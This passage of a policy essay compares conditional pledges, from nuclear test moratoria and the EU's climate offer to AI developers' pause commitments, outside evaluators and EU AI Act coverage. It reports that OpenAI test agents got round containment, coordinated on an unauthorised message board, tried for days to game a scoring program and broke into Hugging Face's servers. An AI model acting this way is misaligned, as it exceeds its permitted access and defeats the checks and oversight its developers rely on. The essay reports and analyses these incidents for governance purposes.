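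That December, Congress re-enacted the 1992 clause in the same words. On a plain reading this did not restore the ban, because foreign states have tested since September 1996. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, said in a September 2026 speech that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year but was probably still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

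Trump's order is also conditional, since he justified it by claiming that Russia and China test in secret. Both deny it. The dispute is about very small explosions. The CTBT permits no self-sustaining chain reaction, but Russia and China may read it as allowing some tiny ones, according to a National Academies study cited by the Congressional Research Service. India, by contrast, announced its tests in 1998, so it was clear that the American condition had been met.

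A country can also muffle a larger test by setting off the device in a big underground cavity instead of packing it tightly into rock. In American experiments in a Mississippi salt dome in the 1960s, a cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, so a one-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 14 tonnes. The NNSA recently used chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect such tests, according to MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connects the experiment with the allegations against China.

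Russia, too, made a conditional pledge: it withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023 but promised not to test as long as the United States refrained. A Russian envoy repeated in November 2026 that Moscow would respond in proportion to any foreign test, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). Each government could therefore cite the other's conduct as grounds to resume testing, and a false accusation could trigger renewed testing as easily as a real test could.

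### The EU's offer of a 30% cut

In March 2007 the EU's heads of government promised to cut emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They also promised to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

Whether an effort was comparable depended partly on the base year. After the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, the United States offered to cut its emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. American emissions had grown since 1990 while European ones had fallen, so the same offers looked very different when measured against 1990 instead of 2005.

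| Offer for 2020 | Cut from 1990 | Cut from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 4% | 17% |
| EU, unconditional | 20% | About 14% |
| EU, conditional | 30% | About 25% |

The American offer was larger than the EU's unconditional promise when measured from 2005, but only a fifth as large when measured from 1990. In 2009 the European Commission proposed judging efforts by income per person, emissions per unit of economic output, past cuts and population growth, but governments never agreed on how to combine these measures.

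Even with a precise definition, the EU probably would not have made the 30% cut. Its 2009 law on its carbon market tied that cut to an international agreement with mandatory reductions, and Copenhagen produced only voluntary pledges. The American offer also depended on a climate bill that failed in the Senate in 2010.

The vagueness weakened the offer as an incentive, because no government could calculate what it had to promise to get the extra European cut. It also helped EU members that disliked the higher target, such as Poland, to argue that other countries had not done enough. Japan and Australia had also made their higher targets depend on other countries' efforts, so several governments were waiting for one another.

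The reward was small in any case. Ten percentage points of the EU's 1990 emissions came to about 0.56 billion tonnes a year, or roughly 1% of the world total, which was unlikely to persuade the United States to remake its energy policy. In 2010 the Commission estimated that a 30% cut would cost the EU €81 billion a year by 2020, compared with €48 billion for 20%.

The EU kept its unconditional promise easily. Emissions in its current 27 member states were about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and about 31% below it in 2020, when the pandemic reduced travel and industrial output. The EU therefore made some of the cuts that it had declined to commit to formally.

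### Comparing the pledges

| | Soviet moratorium | American law | EU offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Further American tests after the expiry date | Any foreign test after September 1996 | Comparable commitments by other developed countries and adequate ones by advanced developing countries |
| Who judged it | Soviet leaders | Nobody named; in practice the president | EU heads of government |
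| Verification | American announcements and seismometers | Foreign announcements and seismometers | National emissions reports could check actual cuts, but the trigger depended on promises |
| Given up first | Almost 19 months of tests | Nine months of tests | A 20% cut, with the other ten points held back |
| Result | Resumed testing in 1987 | Ban lifted in 1998, restraint continued | Never triggered |

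The American pledge lasted longest. Its trigger was easy to observe, at least for large explosions, and the United States had a lead and a substitute for testing. But Moscow could observe American tests just as easily in 1985, so a clear trigger isn't enough to make a pledge succeed. The EU limited its risk by holding back part of its cut, but that also left it with little to offer.

Three cases are too few to show which feature matters most, though they can disprove a simple rule, such as that a clear trigger guarantees success. They are also not independent, since the Russian halt helped produce the American law. The Soviet Union made much the same pledge twice, and Congress responded only to the second, when the end of the Cold War had reduced the demand for new warheads. This suggests that the other side's interests mattered more than the wording of the pledge.

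### Explosions and training runs

The organisation preparing for the CTBT has a worldwide monitoring network that will have 337 sites when complete. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the network was more than 90% ready. The stations record vibrations in the ground, low-frequency sound in the air and water, and radioactive particles. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

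Training an AI model produces no such signal. A satellite may reveal a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even an inspector would need to examine computer records to tell the difference.

Slow detection can make cheating more rewarding than complying, which was worth 3 in the two-country game. Suppose both countries promise a one-year halt. A country that breaks it with an explosion the other detects within a day gets about 1.01, but one that hides a training run for nine months gets 3.25.

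A developer can also hide a training run more easily than a state can hide a nuclear test. A larger nuclear explosion needs a larger cavity to muffle it, and at some size the cavity becomes impractical to dig. A developer can divide a training run among several data centres, which slows it somewhat, or mix it with ordinary commercial work.

The CTBT also has a physical dividing line, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. A limit on AI training would have to be a number, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a model trained below it could still become more capable by computing for longer before it answers. Discovering a violation late would also do more harm with AI. A country that tests a warhead in secret still has to build the weapons, whereas a finished model can be copied and put to work the same day.

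Nuclear states may be able to settle their dispute over small tests by monitoring each other. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor one another's subcritical experiments, according to the Arms Control Association. By contrast, inspectors at a data centre would have no single instrument that could identify a forbidden AI training run. They would need access to the operator's records and a way to check that nobody had altered them. A government is less likely to grant this when the same machines also serve its companies and armed forces.

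## AI pauses conditional on what rivals do

Some AI developers have also made their restraint depend on what their rivals do. A clause to this effect can require a company to hold back as long as its rivals do, or it can release the company from its own rules if they don't. The two kinds are easy to confuse, but only the first makes anyone more careful.

### How Anthropic tied pausing to its lead

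Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

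Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped it. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on many developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. This argument applies the residual-danger version of the handicap objection to companies instead of countries.

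The new policy promises a delay in only two situations, and both depend on competitors.

| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are close and all have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
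| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row may well be the normal state of a competitive industry. Anthropic has to match its close competitors only if it has "strong evidence" about all of them, so one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release it from that obligation. Suppose there are five, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will get evidence about all five only 33% of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It also doesn't define a significant lead, and it judges for itself whether it has one.

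The promises cover only "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, that threshold is met when models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is the probable cause. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That finding does not necessarily meet the threshold, because Anthropic compares the pace with its own past record and does not count a case in which help from AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

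*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could force it to pause. The new policy only moves this flaw, because Anthropic now has an incentive to decide that its lead isn't significant.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change pointed out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He or she accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that a policy meant to be conditional could have said so from the start. The commenter is right about the policy's wording, because Anthropic warned that its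 commitments might change but did not write them to lapse automatically if a rival caught up.

In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. By July it said it would "strongly consider" doing so, which does not require it to pause.

### Two promises that sound alike

Under the Preparedness Framework, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

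This clause is a version of "I continue if you continue", whereas a conditional pause needs the promise "I stop if you stop". Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each test new models for 60 days before release, and Alder has made one of these promises.

| Date in 2027 | Birch's move | Alder under "I continue if you continue" | Alder under "I stop if you stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Cuts its testing to 40 days | May cut its own testing to 40 days | Keeps testing for 60 days |
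| 1 June | Stops training because its newest model evades monitoring | May carry on | Must stop too |
| 1 September | Resumes training, with 40 days of testing | May keep testing for 40 days | May resume, with 60 days of testing |

If Alder's rule is "I continue if you continue", it copies Birch's worst decision, to cut testing, but not its best, to pause. If Alder's rule is "I stop if you stop", it pauses when Birch does, and Birch's cut in testing gives it no new excuse to cut its own, though it could still do so for other reasons.

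The damage grows if both companies may lower their standards to match each other's. Each probably thinks its own tests are better. If each believes seven days of its own testing are worth eight of the other's, Alder answers Birch's 40 days with 35, Birch answers with about 31, and two more cuts bring testing down to about 23 days, though each company can still claim to be as careful as its rival.

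OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent this. It would work if the companies agreed on how to compare safeguards, because neither could then let its safeguards fall below the other's. But if each makes its own comparison, as Alder and Birch do, safeguards can still weaken.

Anthropic's policy contains both kinds of promise. The company must match competitors that have strong safeguards, which raises its own standards. It must also delay while it is ahead, but only until a competitor catches up, no matter how careless that competitor is.

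### From Davos to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Company leaders have gone further in their public remarks than in their policies. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer who asked that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted more time, but saw little prospect of an enforceable deal with China. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work something out.

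In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and in September Amodei linked to it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI was starting to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July. He did not propose halting training. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

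His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

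Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what others did. Agreements between companies or governments need other parties to join, and Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Anthropic adopted evaluators on its own, but this was the least burdensome step, since evaluators don't slow a company down much by themselves. Without them, though, nobody could check a later promise to slow down, so they are a sensible place to begin.

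Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding "we will do the same", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* adds that several OpenAI executives had suggested that leading laboratories should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed time to build confidence in their safety measures. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company can still use a model it holds back to build the next one, so Musk's version would not slow the race inside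 the laboratories.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic kept most of its promise within five weeks. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

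On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, under narrower terms than METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
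| Conversations with employees | METR asked for private interviews | Freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs its confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

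The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to fulfil the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed with five other companies in September, and did not mention the promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as under pressure, with California suing it over "loss of control" incidents. OpenAI therefore had reasons besides matching Anthropic to let evaluators in.

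Still, the exchange between the two companies worked better than most conditional pledges. Anthropic moved first, at a modest sacrifice, and OpenAI partly followed just over two months after Altman's promise.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is using the time to move more than a hundred additional technical staff to safety and related work, while smaller research projects continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

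Anthropic did not make this delay depend on what its competitors did, and none of the reasons it gave would trigger the promises in its written policy. So far it has shown more restraint than it promised.

It is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make the next generation more capable, though it may use it for security and safety research. If it finished such a model every 120 days, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 12%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 50% to 75%. The actual increase would be smaller in each case, because the company could keep using older models to develop the successor during the wait.

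The law he proposes would bind every company at or near the frontier. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, it would require risk assessments before training and internal use, outside testing and audits, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that didn't meet the requirements. A company that obeyed the law would not have to trust its American competitors to do the same.

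Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first argument depends on what others do, so he might oppose a full pause even if China joined it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. The request is fair, since a conditional offer means little if nobody knows which condition would satisfy the person making it.

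A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Their proposal concerns future systems and does not commit OpenAI to matching Anthropic's delay.

### Two treaties for states

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Member countries, including at least the United States and China, would agree to stop potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Their public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. The pause would end when researchers had learned enough to control such systems.

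The trigger for this pause is a danger rather than a rival's behaviour, though no country would be bound without the others. That makes the treaty easier to sign, because members give up nothing until the institutes raise the alarm. But it also delays the hardest decision until the gains from continuing look largest. If the American institute saw a loss of control coming and the Chinese one did not, each government would have to decide whether the other was mistaken or stalling.

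The Observatory expects that once the major powers had signed, they would want to verify each other's compliance and stop outsiders from building uncontrollable AI. They would have to set up the inspections long before the alarm, because a system for monitoring data centres would take time to build.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP from the start, rather than only after an alarm. It would back the cap by monitoring chips and limiting their sale to outsiders. Lotus, the hypothetical Hangzhou model, would exceed that cap forty times over. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, its developer could legally train it as long as the institutes saw no risk of losing control.

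Inspectors could check the cap on computation more easily than a judgement about control. But the cap would require governments to give up larger models now because of a danger that many of them doubt.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

By early December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly offered to limit its own AI development if the other did the same, though the two were in dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, negotiated for 12 hours in New York on 20 September. They agreed to meet again in Shenzhen in two months, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent wanted a line for reporting incidents, followed by common procedures for uncontrollable AI agents and for cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups. Presidents Trump and Xi approved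 an alert channel at their summit later that month.

An alert channel restrains neither side, and setting one up takes preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Matching reporting laws would themselves be a small reciprocal rule. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

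Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen the following week. But Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and He do not appear to have held their follow-up meeting on AI there, and that the status of the dialogue and the alert channel is unclear.

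Chinese officials have been more open to common rules than to a slowdown. In October, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for China and the US to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident. He also argued that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests.

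Amodei's plan was unlikely to win Beijing over. In his September essay, he also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry called his warnings fearmongering (The News International, 2026, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*). Amodei wants export controls to stay while the two governments negotiate. If China agreed to slow down, it would then gain American restraint but not access to chips, and it has reason to suspect that the controls are meant to keep it behind whether or not it agrees.

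The controls may be wise for other reasons, and Washington could hardly drop them in return for a promise it can't check. It could offer to ease them in stages as inspections proved reliable, but no such offer has appeared.

### Is a conditional offer just talk?

Hassabis could expect that some company or country would always refuse to pause, so he would never have to act on his answer at Davos. The answer therefore doesn't show whether he wanted to slow down or only to sound responsible, since an executive with either aim would have given it.

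Talk can still matter when each side would stop if it trusted the other. In the two-country game, once trade measures had cut the free-rider's payoff, a player did better by holding back if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to hold back too. Suppose Alder puts that chance at 40%, and Birch then announces that it will stop if Alder does. If every sincere company and 80% of insincere ones would make this announcement, Alder should raise its estimate only to about 45%, which is still too low for it to stop.

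Now suppose that Birch delays a training run for six weeks, and that only 20% of insincere companies would do the same. Alder's estimate rises to 77%, which is enough. By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay gives its competitors far better evidence of its sincerity than any essay. The evidence is imperfect because the delay also served Anthropic's own security, and because the company could better afford to wait after just raising $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Such a signal also fails if the other side prefers to carry on regardless, as happened when the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in 1985.

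Even promises that are easy to make can become hard to break. Altman's promise, "and we will do the same", gave researchers a standard by which to criticise OpenAI's programme two months later, and OpenAI had to defend the gap between the promise and the programme. The embarrassment did not give the evaluators access to the company's internal messages, but without the promise researchers would have had nothing to hold OpenAI to.

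The offers have also led to METR working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, though with narrower assignments at OpenAI, and a later agreement could use this access. If each company promised to observe a 14-day wait as long as the other did, METR might be able to check both, provided OpenAI widened its access. No outside evaluator is known to have comparable access to both an American and a Chinese developer.

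## The Hugging Face attack and risks that market rules do not reach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the attack and did not intend to. The EU AI Act binds developers mainly when they sell something in Europe, so it may not apply to a model like this one.

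### What the agents did

OpenAI gave several of its models a very hard test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the restrictions, began exchanging messages and searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data.

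OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a coordinated attack that lasted several days. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. More than 700 joined the break-in, according to ECO.

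No human told the agents to do it. Greenblatt writes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI adds that this effort gained them nothing, because its version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had not affected its other customers' models or datasets, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. OpenAI's slowness to notice is more worrying. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off, and OpenAI did not connect the two until 20 July.

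In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. The outside investigators could add little about them because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

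Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Two exclusions in Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limit what the Commission can do. Paragraph 6 exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Paragraph 8 exempts any research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market or into service.

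Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act's definition supports him. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a user, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

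A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, the official said, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The virus comparison is a good argument for a law on escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is that law. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of official answers about the Act, lists research and development before release among the exemptions. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also said in Dublin in October that the rules cover every advanced model placed on the European market, whether its developer is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco (ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026)). OpenAI never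 placed the main model in this attack on any market.

The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that paragraph 8 does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". This argument probably fails, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside.

The stronger argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. OpenAI is already such a provider because of the models it sells in Europe, so the Commission could say that it must also control the risks of developing its next models. OpenAI could reply that Article 55 covers only the development of models that reach the market, and that the exemption in paragraph 8 would otherwise mean very little. Agents based on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6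 Sol, also copied some of Hugging Face's private data. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim the exemption for any model it was already selling in Europe at the time.

Scannell's reading of the text is the better one for a model that its developer never deliberately releases from the laboratory. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, says the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first court battles with the companies. Even if the Commission won, it could act only after an escape, because its official has said it has no power over the test itself. A rule requiring secure test environments would have to apply earlier.

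Ordinary law still applies to the break-in. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove when a company's agents did something the company did not know about.

### The Commission's questions

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the first incidents before telling the public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it made its first formal requests later that month.

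Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating the two companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong a word. Constantin notes that, by Virkkunen's account, the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked, among other things, about the security of the environments in which models run. The inquiry reported in October may therefore have been the same as the August questionnaire.

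The questions of 6 November were clearly about the break-ins. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every case in which a model had breached containment, including any not yet in the news. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen had told the panel that incidents had also involved Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that test models for others.

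The AI Office updated the panel on its enforcement work on 23 November. By early December it had not announced a formal investigation, a finding or a fine. But according to Mätzler, it has opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a scientific adviser to help test models. The channel could be more useful than another questionnaire, because an employee who sees agents misbehave can report it before managers understand what is happening.

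### Models that developers use only for research

A developer might keep its best model inside the company to help build the next one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests how valuable this can be.

The AI Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the law without creating duties. According to Recital 97, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Act's duties do not apply to a model that a company uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release.

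Suppose the Seattle company that makes the hypothetical model Cascade trains a much better successor and uses it only to write the code for a third model, which it will sell in Europe. The Commission could call the successor essential to that product, while the company could call it a research tool that never left Seattle. Both readings are reasonable, so neither side can be sure what the Commission can require of the company.

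By the time the third model goes on sale and the duties clearly apply, the successor may already have escaped, or a thief may have copied it. It may also have helped the company train a system that nobody there knows how to control. The AI Office is at least following the subject. Uuk reports that in November the Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of AI incidents and the automation of AI research.

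### Military and intelligence use

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. It said they refuse less often than its ordinary models when handling classified material. If a European defence ministry bought a similar system and used it only for intelligence work, the AI Act would not apply to it, because Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The Act would still cover the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to European businesses.

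The EU had little choice about the exemption, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. American and Chinese armed forces would not have accepted European inspectors in any case. But the exemption covers the uses that matter most to people who worry about losing a military lead. The American government cannot use a market rule to check whether its rival is being equally careful, or to slow the rival down.

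### DeepSeek after Italy blocked it

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot quickly became popular in Europe. Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

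Anyone in Italy could still download R1 itself. DeepSeek had published its weights under a licence that lets people use and change the model freely, and Hugging Face and others hosted copies. The order still made sense as a privacy measure. The Italian authority had no reason to object to the downloads, because a person who runs the model on their own computer sends nothing to China.

The same kind of order would fail against a model that was dangerous in itself, since downloaded copies would keep working. People who download a model can also change it. Within a month of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions censored in China. Someone else could remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

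R1 would also have escaped the AI Act's strictest duties. DeepSeek reported that the model underneath it used 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this comes to

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would have to notice the danger before many people had downloaded it. OpenAI expects that outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

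### Stolen models

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not get all the copies removed. LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards, and Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor. But the leak showed that a developer has little control over a model once a single copy gets out.

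The AI Act's duty to protect models against theft helps if the developer sells in Europe and the Act already covers the model. It helps less with an unreleased model, which is often the more valuable target. The Act also places no useful duty on the thief, because a criminal group or intelligence service that runs a stolen copy outside Europe has no product for the Commission to take off the market.

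Theft also weakens the case for restraint by one country. If a developer delays a model's release for a year to test it, and a rival steals the model in the second month, the rival gets the capability without the tests. OpenAI has tightened control over its model weights since July, which reduces this risk without slowing research much.

### A country with no European sales to lose

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, develops a family of language models called GigaChat. The EU froze the bank's European assets in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine and has forbidden Europeans to do business with it. A threat to keep GigaChat off the European market would therefore not deter Sberbank, which has already lost that market.

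GigaChat is not among the world's most capable models, and Russia is short of advanced chips. Sanctions and chip controls may limit what Sberbank can build more than any AI law could. But the same indifference would be a serious problem in a country with more computing power. A government that wants a system for its own use, and expects a large military advantage from it, will not give it up to keep its companies' sales in Germany.

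### What California and New York require before release

Some American state laws apply earlier in a model's development than the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

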